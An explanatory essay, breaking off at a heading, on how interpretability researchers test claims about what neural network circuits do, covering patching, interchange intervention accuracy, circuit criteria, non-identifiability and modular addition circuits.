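# How interpretability researchers decide what a neural network circuit is for

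## What it means to say what a circuit is for

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks to explain what the networks do. The field exists because engineers don't write those computations themselves. They choose a network's layout and a training procedure, and the procedure produces the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this as specifying how models learn but not what they learn.

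A neural network turns an input into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces an output at the last layer. The multipliers are called weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, to make the outputs less wrong. In a language model, the input is text, and the output is a score, called a logit, for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A further step turns the logits into probabilities.

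Researchers divide this calculation into components, which are any parts they can assign a role to. A neuron is a small component, a single number in one layer. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component produces on a given input. Most current language models are transformers, which process all positions in the text in parallel. Their attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Given "The capital of France is", for example, an attention head at "is" can copy information about "France". MLP layers sit between the layers of attention heads and work on one position at a time. A component can also be a feature, which is a direction in the network's activations (in effect a weighted mixture of many neurons) that researchers take to represent one property of the text.

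A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) represents the whole network as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and a circuit as the part of that graph responsible for the behaviour. The paper studies GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by present standards but still has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. After finding a handful of heads that plainly matter, researchers naturally ask what those heads are for, but that question has more than one meaning.

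### Four things "function" can mean

Take the human heart. It speeds up when its owner runs, it pumps blood, and it makes a thumping sound.

"The heart speeds up during exercise" is a claim about response, or when a part becomes active. Much of what people write about neurons is of this kind ("this neuron is active on French text"), and recordings alone can support it.

"The heart pumps blood" is usually a claim about causal role. The philosopher Robert Cummins held in "Functional Analysis" (1975) that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that we want to explain. Pumping is what the heart contributes to circulation. Many readers find it odd that, on this account, functions depend on the capacity under study. If we want to explain a doctor's ability to detect a leaking valve with a stethoscope, the heart's thump has a function too.

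Larry Wright, in "Functions" (1973), wanted a definition that would keep the thump out. For him the function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there. People have hearts because hearts pump, and nobody has a heart because hearts thump. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), tied a similar idea to history: ancestral hearts pumped, their owners survived, and so hearts went on being reproduced. On her account a heart too diseased to pump still has pumping as its function, which is why one can call it defective. This is selected function. For a network, the counterpart of natural selection is training, and a component has the selected function Y if doing Y made the outputs less wrong and training produced or kept the component for that reason. (The analogy is loose. Training reshapes a single network; it doesn't breed from the survivors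 of a population.)

Intent is a goal that belongs to a whole creature rather than to a part such as its heart. A runner's wish to catch a bus is an example. Someone who says that a language model is planning a rhyme, or trying to deceive its user, is attributing intent to the model.

These claims are easy to confuse. If a feature is active whenever a chatbot outputs a falsehood, that activity is a response. If suppressing the feature makes falsehoods rarer, the feature also has a causal role in producing them. Its selected function depends on whether training strengthened it because falsehoods earned reward, which neither the recordings nor the suppression experiment tests directly. Whether the model meant to mislead anyone is a separate question. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who bring methods from neuroscience to interpretability, list research questions about AI deception that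 range from which heads and layers support the behaviour to how a model represents "the intention to deceive". In their view, researchers have mostly studied the heads and layers.

A common error in saying what a circuit is for is to mistake a by-product for something that arose to serve a purpose. Biologists call a by-product mistaken for an adaptation a spandrel, after an example in "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979), by the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. In the cathedral of St Mark in Venice, a dome rests on rounded arches, and a tapering triangular space, the spandrel, is left wherever two arches meet beneath it. Any dome set on arches leaves these spaces, but artists filled the ones in St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin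 accused their colleagues of making the same mistake when they found a use for a trait and concluded that the trait evolved for that use.

The same mistake is easy to make with networks. Researchers often study a behaviour using a narrow artificial task, but training covered an enormous range of text. A component that contributes a lot to the task may have formed because it helped with something else, or as a side effect of changes that training made elsewhere. Experiments on the finished network can still establish the component's causal role, but identifying its selected function requires evidence about training, such as when the component appeared and whether it still appears when the supposed benefit is removed. Wang and colleagues suggested that certain heads that lower the right answer's score might help the model hedge its predictions during training, and they labelled this as speculation.

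### Two routes to an explanation

An explanation of a circuit has to be at the right level. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, which He and colleagues illustrate with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation, such as decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and follows steps such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it runs on gears or silicon. Anyone with a neural network's weights can read off every multiplication, so the implementation is already known and researchers have to work out the algorithm. A candidate explanation is a proposal about the algorithm that is specific enough to test against rivals.

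One way to get such a proposal is to find the circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did. They started at the output and searched for the heads that directly affected it. They looked at which words those heads drew information from, proposed a job for the heads, and designed experiments to test that job. Then they moved one step back to whatever fed into those heads. This method keeps the proposal close to the facts because it is based on the network's own parts. But the interpreter has already seen the results that the interpretation must fit, and a plausible story is easy to invent. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, warn of "just-so" stories with no connection to the model's internal workings.

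The other way is to begin with an algorithm. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) write down the steps a network might follow, search the network for places that could hold the intermediate results, and test each place by experiment. They tried this on two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of "every", "no" and "not". One network, adapted from the language model BERT, got 88% of the hard test items right, while a simpler one got 46%. They found a partial match to the known logical procedure for the task in the BERT network and no match in the simpler one. This method requires researchers to state their hypothesis before they look, but it finds only what they thought to look for, and a partial match doesn't show what the rest of the network is doing.

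### Removing and replacing activations

Both routes depend on intervention, because recordings of a network's activations can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. Researchers can often train a small auxiliary program, called a probe, to read a property off the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Someone with good enough apparatus could do it, but that would not show that the pond uses the word.

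The simplest intervention is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with something uninformative and seeing what the network can no longer do. The choice of replacement matters. Zero may be a value the component never produces, and later layers may depend on the component's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and used averages instead. Averaging over a set of reference sentences removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays constant. If the sentences share a grammatical template and differ in their names, the average loses which name it was but preserves the fact that a name was there. An ablation result is therefore always relative to a reference set. Millière and Buckner also note that a single neuron often takes part in representing several concepts, so ablating it disturbs more than the one under study.

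Patching is a more delicate method that replaces an activation with the value the same component had on a different, carefully chosen input. Millière and Buckner give the standard example. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store all the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". Finally, they run the Germany sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component was carrying something that makes the difference between the two sentences. Repeating this for every component shows which ones are important. Researchers usually measure the effect by the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Berlin".

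The method also works in reverse. Wang and colleagues ran the model on normal sentences, replaced activations with those from the same sentences with random names, and checked whether performance dropped.

Patching in the two directions can give conflicting results. Suppose two heads both carry "France" to the end of the sentence and either would be enough. Restoring one of them in the Germany run brings "Paris" back, so that head looks important. Spoiling one of them in the France run does nothing, because the other still carries "France", so the spoiled head looks useless. If the model needs both heads, spoiling either one makes it lose "Paris", while restoring only one doesn't bring "Paris" back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

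### Testing an algorithm by swapping its intermediate results

Besides locating important parts, patching can test whether a network uses a proposed algorithm, provided that the algorithm implies what each swap should do. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores the sum at some location, then adds z.

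Given the input 1, 2, 3, the algorithm outputs 6. If its intermediate sum is replaced with the value it has on the input 4, 5, 6, which is 4 + 5 = 9, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network in the same way, researchers run it on 1, 2, 3 while overwriting the activation at the location in question with its activation from 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 12.

One successful swap proves very little, because the result would also have been 12 (1 + 11) if the location had stored y + z. With 4, 5, 9 as the second input, the swap should give 12 again if the location stores x + y, but 15 if it stores y + z. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. Three digits make a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs, which a computer can check. Nobody can run all the pairs for a language model, so researchers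 test a sample.

Perfect agreement is rare outside toy examples, so the usual report is a percentage, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^{2}}\sum_{b\in X}\sum_{s\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\,A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

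Here X is the set of inputs, b is the base input that the network is running on, and s is the source input that supplies the replacement value. A is the algorithm, V is one of its intermediate values, N is the network, and L is the location that supposedly holds V. The arrow means "overwritten with the value it takes on s". The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't. If the base and source are always the same input, overwriting has no effect, and IIA reduces to the rate at which the network's answers match the algorithm's.

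The same paper gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes two hidden numbers, h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and answers "true" when their sum is more than 1. The hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), replacing the base's first input with the source's gives the algorithm 1 and 1, so it answers "true". The same swap in the network combines h₁ = 0.45 from the source with h₂ = 0.5 from the base, for a total of 0.95, so it answers "false". There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and either value can be swapped, which makes 32 cases. The algorithm and the network disagree in 6 of them, so the IIA is 81.25%, even though the network answers correctly on all four possible inputs.

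A low IIA is not evidence of faults in ordinary use, because a swap can put the network into a state that no real input would ever produce. One might object that this makes the test unfair. Geiger and colleagues would reply that to have a certain causal structure is to behave in certain ways under intervention, including interventions that never occur on their own. Someone who wants to predict how a network will act on unfamiliar inputs has reason to agree with them.

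A low score can also come from looking in the wrong place. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built another network for the same true-or-false task, whose weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. The network fails when tested neuron by neuron, but it passes every swap once the coordinate axes are turned back by 20 degrees, because each input then lies along its own axis. They therefore had a computer search for the directions that score best. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies this method to Llama, Meta's family of language models, to study arithmetic on cyclic concepts. The drawback is that a wide enough search becomes more likely to find some set of directions that passes.

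### Three tests for a circuit

IIA scores an algorithm. For circuits found by the other route, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking whether the list of parts is right. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F the average performance on the task, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. They measure F(C) by ablating everything outside C.

A circuit C is faithful if it performs about as well as the full network M, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures performance. Faithfulness is necessary, but a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel, and either is enough to get the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an account that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of the mechanism.

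Completeness closes that gap by requiring the circuit and the network to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖ means "without". If C contains only C₁ and K is all of C₁, removing K leaves the circuit empty, but the network can still perform the task using C₂, so the difference is large.

Minimality means that every part of the circuit contributes. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, meaning that removing v makes a real difference once K has been removed. The definition includes K because circuits can contain backups. If the circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one piece of C₁ changes nothing, but that piece becomes indispensable once C₂ is removed.

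Nobody can fully check completeness for any but the smallest circuits. A circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets and searched for the worst ones.

A list of components could pass all three tests without explaining what any of them does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a related distinction between behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Two cash registers can print identical totals through different intermediate steps if one works in decimal and the other in binary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation that others should match. This is hard to reconcile with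 work on very small networks in which many incompatible explanations pass the same tests, which researchers call non-identifiability.

### Why a part can matter without revealing its job

In the earlier example of a network that adds three digits, ablating the location that is supposed to hold x + y makes the sums come out wrong. Ablating it would have the same effect if the location held only x, or if it held nothing about the digits and supplied a constant that later layers need. The experiment therefore shows that the location matters but can't distinguish between these hypotheses.

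Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the same intervention effect may fit several accounts of that operation. The paper is an argument about method, with no new experiments, and it relies on neuroscience, where researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. Its best example is the zebra finch. Briefly silencing a certain song region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but permanently destroying the region disrupts it only temporarily. Anyone who had done only the first experiment would probably have concluded that the region produces the song. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing disrupts the regions downstream,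 so the experiment measures that disruption as well as the loss of the target. Neural networks pose a similar problem, because later components sometimes compensate for an ablated head.

Their remedy is to state the proposed operation first and derive predictions that its rivals don't share: where the effect of an intervention should appear, which downstream quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same. Even the swap test can fall short of this standard. Suppose the location in the adding network holds x and y side by side, and the network adds them later. Overwriting the location then replaces both digits together, and the output is exactly what the x + y hypothesis predicts for all million pairs. IIA is 100% even though the location never holds the sum. To tell the two hypotheses apart, one would have to overwrite part of the location and see whether x can change without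 y.

Geiger and colleagues found a case of this in their work on searching for directions. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. They then tested the hypothesis that the model stores a yes-or-no value for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%. But when they decomposed the stored representation, they found two separate representations, one for the identity of each word, and no encoding of the relation between them. They did the same with a second network, trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. The IIA was again 100%, but this network's representation of "these two are equal" did not decompose into representations of the individual objects.

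## A network small enough to list every explanation

A wrong hypothesis can get a perfect score on the swap test, as one did on the network that compared pairs of words. In a language model, nobody can list all the other hypotheses, so nobody can count how many would have scored as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) instead trained networks of a few neurons, small enough for a computer to try almost every explanation of a given kind.

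Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true (P in the table) and that the inputs aren't both true (Q). Another is to check that either A is true and B is false (R) or B is true and A is false (S).

| A | B | P: A or B | Q: not (A and B) | P and Q | R: A and not B | S: B and not A | R or S |
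|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both formulas give the right output on every row, so a network's outputs can't show which one it uses, but changing its intermediate values can. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 0, and we overwrite one intermediate value with the value it has when the inputs are 1 and 1. Overwriting P changes the output to 1, since Q is already 1. Overwriting R leaves the output at 0, since R is 0 in both cases. A full explanation of an XOR network would say which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether the field's usual tests identify a single such explanation.

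### Four searches

The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. For the route that starts from a circuit, a computer search tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that made no mistakes.

It then tried to read every neuron in each perfect circuit as a logic gate, which turns one or two true-or-false values into another. This meant picking a cutoff, counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and checking that the result matched some gate applied to the neurons feeding in. A perfect circuit had 535.8 complete readings on average.

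For the route that starts from an algorithm, the computer can list the 56 XOR formulas made of "and", "or" and "not" that are shallow enough to fit in the network, with a depth of up to three steps. It can then try every way of assigning a formula's intermediate values to sets of neurons and keep the assignments, or mappings, with an IIA of 100%. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas in this first example. Both fit, and together they had 159 perfect mappings (not counting nested versions of the same mapping separately).

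In total, the seven neurons have 45,702 explanations. The term non-identifiability comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data could determine its value. Méloux and colleagues call a method non-identifiable if its tests can't distinguish between incompatible explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. They count two explanations as incompatible if the algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is assigned to different places in the network.

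By that definition most of the 45,702 are incompatible, but the number exaggerates the disagreement. It counts a circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection added separately, though nobody would call them rival theories. The second would fail the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, which requires every part to contribute.

### Where the extra readings come from

Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network of the same size in more detail. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. They print all 24 readings of one circuit, which shows how the total gets so large.

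One neuron in the first hidden layer is a "not both" gate if the cutoff is at −0.003 and a "neither" gate if it is at 0.321. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are true, highest when neither is, and somewhere between when one is. The natural description is that the neuron registers how many inputs are true. But the search allows only yes-or-no values, so it has to round this off, and it can do so in two ways. Some of the non-identifiability therefore comes from the vocabulary of the explanations and not from the network. (A richer vocabulary would also bring in new candidates, so it might not reduce the total.)

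Other readings share a cutoff but assign different gates to the same neuron. One neuron in the second hidden layer can be read as an "or" gate or as a gate that copies its first input and ignores its second. When its first input is read as "not both" and its second as "neither", the two gates differ only if the network's inputs are both true and both false at once, which can't happen. An intervention could create that combination inside the network by running it on 0 and 0 while overwriting the "not both" neuron with its activation from 1 and 1. The search for readings uses only ordinary inputs, so it can't determine which gate is right.

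The swap test was much more selective on this network. Only 4 of the 56 formulas fit, in 12 ways in total. All four use only "both are true", "at least one is true" and their negations, and two are the same formula except that one negates the other's intermediate values. The formula "R or S" from the table is not among them. Networks of this size averaged about 10 perfect mappings and 107,000 readings. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal, and reading Méloux and colleagues as saying that any explanation is acceptable goes too far. But even the strict test almost never narrowed the mappings to one.

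### An alignment map that does the work itself

Méloux and colleagues looked for intermediate values in whole neurons. In larger networks researchers often use distributed alignment search, the method with which Geiger and colleagues had a computer find the best-scoring directions. It relies on an alignment map, φ, which converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. The map has to be invertible, so that the coordinates can be turned back into activations. The researcher reserves some of the coordinates for an intermediate value V. A swap then replaces only the base's V coordinates with the source's and converts the mixture back:

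$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_s)_V,\;\varphi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Here h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, and the network finishes its computation from h′. If the output differs from the algorithm's, training adjusts φ to make agreement more likely while the network's weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues allowed φ only to rotate the coordinates, although their code also allows reflections, which makes no difference to its power.

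Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, with an IIA of 100%, on five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all texts, and of all images of a given resolution.
- Different inputs never give the same activations at any layer, so the network loses no information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely have this property, ignoring rounding.
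- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

To illustrate the proof with the network that adds three digits, let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 9. No two inputs share the same activations, so the activations identify the input, and φ can encode that identity in every coordinate. After a swap, the V coordinates identify the source and the rest identify the base. No single input produces such a mixture, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it without affecting the network's ordinary runs. If V is supposed to hold x + y, we choose φ so that φ⁻¹ sends the mixture to activations for which the network answers 12. If V is supposed to hold y + z, we choose φ so that the answer is 15. Either hypothesis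 then passes every swap, even if the network never computed either sum, because φ computes the sum instead.

This is always possible with an invertible φ. The inputs can be numbered, so the mixtures can be too, but the activations that lead to a given answer form a continuum, so there are enough to give each mixture its own. A rotation lacks this freedom because it applies the same linear transformation to every activation.

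### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small invertible neural networks to serve as non-linear choices of φ.

They began by training a network on Geiger and colleagues' task of matched and mismatched pairs. The hypothesis was that the network computes the two comparisons separately and then compares the results. With rotations, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect at every layer. The drop could therefore be mistaken for evidence of where the network keeps the comparisons. On a copy of the network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA above 80%.

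Another hypothesis was that the network copies the first object and does the rest in one step. The IIA for this hypothesis stayed around 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of those same swaps right, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get above 55%. They conclude that the map guaranteed by the theorem was probably too complicated for their small invertible network to represent.

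The results are more striking for Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm stores one intermediate value, which of the two names is repeated, and outputs the other name. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights at all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model only begins to manage the task around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because an untrained model fails the fifth assumption, so the evidence here is purely experimental. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the work on five training runs with different seeds, they found no alignment for one of them, and they suspect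 that they had trained the map badly.

Sutter and colleagues agree that the map in their theorem overfits, and call it an extreme case. For the experiments, they point out that they scored the maps on sentences the maps had not been trained on, but the same names appeared in the training and test sentences. When they used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still reached 100%, and a rotation also did reasonably well.

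The objection is at least partly right, so researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, then test both maps on names or objects that neither was fitted to. A high score on the trained network means much more if the score on the untrained copy is low. Untrained networks are a useful control for other methods too, since written labels for features can also score well on them. But the separate-names result comes from one task and one size of model, and passing the check wouldn't make the explanation unique, because several different maps could carry over to new names.

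### Ways to narrow the choice

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the possibility that researchers may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Researchers have had a similar argument over distributed alignment search. Critics objected that a swap can work by activating pathways that are normally inactive, and the method's defenders replied, among other things, that people can still use the resulting explanations to predict and control behaviour.

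That reply is good enough for steering a network under conditions like those of the test. It is less help for removing a step, because two explanations that put the step in different neurons imply different deletions. The comparison with physics also overstates how far the explanations agree. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, whereas "P and Q" and "R or S" predict different results when a researcher overwrites an intermediate value.

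Another option is to choose the sparsest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would work, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it needs one extra neuron. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained even after they considered sparsity. Nothing in these experiments rewarded the network for being efficient either, so it may compute something twice. If it does, the sparsest circuit will fail the completeness test.

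Restricting alignment maps to linear ones such as rotations would block the proof by Sutter and colleagues, and they recommend it where there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant values linearly. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rotation's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own skill, as one would hope. But the assumption of linearity needs support, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix (a looser definition of "linear" still allows some shapes like these). They lean towards the linear view but say that they can't justify it formally. Their title calls this a dilemma because researchers who use only linear maps may miss what is there, while those who use unrestricted maps will find whatever they look for. Requiring linear maps would not guarantee a unique explanation either,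 since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings without rotating anything.

Stricter tests might do better. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula, such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", can be made true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right 99.76% of the time. In their account, the first layer parses the clauses and the second tries out assignments of true and false to the variables. They require such an explanation to have as many steps as the network has components, and to include translations from activations into the explanation's symbols and back. It must also satisfy four axioms at each step, on all but a small fraction of inputs.

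| Axiom | What one runs | What the result must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation's steps from the start up to i | The network's activations after component i, translated into symbols |
| Component equivalence | The explanation's step i alone, starting from the network's translated activations | The network's activations after component i, translated into symbols |
| Prefix replaceability | The explanation up to step i, translated back into activations, then the rest of the network | The network's normal output |
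| Component replaceability | The network with only component i replaced by the explanation's step | The network's normal output |

The prefix axioms are needed because errors can build up. Each step of an explanation may be nearly right when it starts from the network's own activations, while the steps run in sequence diverge from the network. Palumbo and colleagues observe that a well-known analysis of a network trained on modular addition offered evidence similar to what the two component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms. Checking all four requires only a set of test inputs and a count of failures.

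These axioms test every intermediate step, whereas the circuit search by Méloux and colleagues checked only the final answer. But they probably wouldn't single out one reading of the XOR circuit. Whether two first-layer neurons are read as "not both" and "neither" or the other way round, they separate the same three cases (no true inputs, one, or two), so one could translate either reading back into suitable activations. The four axioms also don't limit how complicated the translations can be. If every input has its own activations, an elaborate translation could turn them into whatever symbols the explanation requires, and another could turn those symbols back into activations that give the right answer. Sutter and colleagues found the same loophole in alignment maps. Palumbo and colleagues call the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and leave two more informal ones for later work.

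### From seven neurons to a language model

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to large models, because the experiments give conflicting evidence. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing, and the circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. If width were all that mattered, it would be hopeless to look for a single explanation in a language model.

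But the researchers also trained networks with three neurons per layer on up to six logic gates at once, and the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four. They had expected this, because a network with more to do has fewer parts to spare for any one task. Language models have vastly more neurons than these networks and vastly more to do, and nobody can work out the net effect by extending two trends from networks this small. Training the networks to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit, but not the number of mappings for each.

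They tried only one larger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three and a single output. They searched only the tiny final part and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. The final part receives more realistic inputs than the XOR network does, but it is hardly bigger, so the result is little evidence about larger networks.

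These small networks show that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly, or an algorithm can have an IIA of 100%, without being the only explanation. Méloux and colleagues list papers that talk about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one. Anyone who thinks large models have only one circuit per task now has to show what makes them different from these small networks. Researchers have also found several circuits for the same task in real language models.

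## Addition modulo a prime: rival accounts of small networks

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 is one more than 12. The networks in this section add modulo a prime number p, usually 59 or 113. Each network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and has to output c, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6.

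The task falls between XOR and language in complexity. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 input pairs, so a computer can run them all, but the network has hundreds of neurons, enough to learn a method that nobody expected. Networks trained on the task can also show grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on pairs they weren't trained on. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. It soon got those right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it began to get them right too. They wanted to know what the network had learned by the end of this jump.

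### Adding angles: the clock

They found that the network turns numbers into angles. Its embedding of a, the learned list of numbers that represents a, contains the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The same is true for b. At frequency 1, the numbers sit around the circle in order, like hours on a clock face. At frequency 2, each step covers twice the angle. Counting up to p always leads back to the start, so adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

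The network can find the point for the angle w(a + b) by multiplying coordinates that it already has:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

It then compares this point with the angle wc of each possible answer:

$$\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc=\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The result is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these terms over several frequencies.

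One frequency would be enough if the network calculated perfectly. But at frequency 1 with p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998, so a small error could make the network pick the wrong number. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

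The evidence for this account, which later researchers named the clock, is strong by the standards of the field. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. The weights from the MLP layer to the logits depend almost entirely on ten directions in the layer's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by half. When they removed only those ten, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Most of this evidence, however, tests only one stage of the calculation at a time.

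*Progress measures* also provides rare evidence about selected function. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues tested the network with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes and was largely in place by 9,400. Performance on unseen pairs jumped after that, as the network shed its memorised answers. Training included weight decay, a steady pressure towards small weights, and the circuit solved the task with smaller weights than memorising did. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked. This is a reason to think that training kept the circuit because it gave right answers with small weights.

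The frequencies a network uses seem to be an accident of its random starting weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse a two-layer network in which frequencies compete within each neuron until one dominates, and the starting weights determine which one. Whether a neuron settles on one frequency depends on the conditions of training, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not do so.

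Researchers have found similar structure in networks other than the original. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account to other groups (sets whose members combine by a rule, much as numbers add). *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons in networks trained on a generalised version of the task, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images.

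### Averaging points: the pizza

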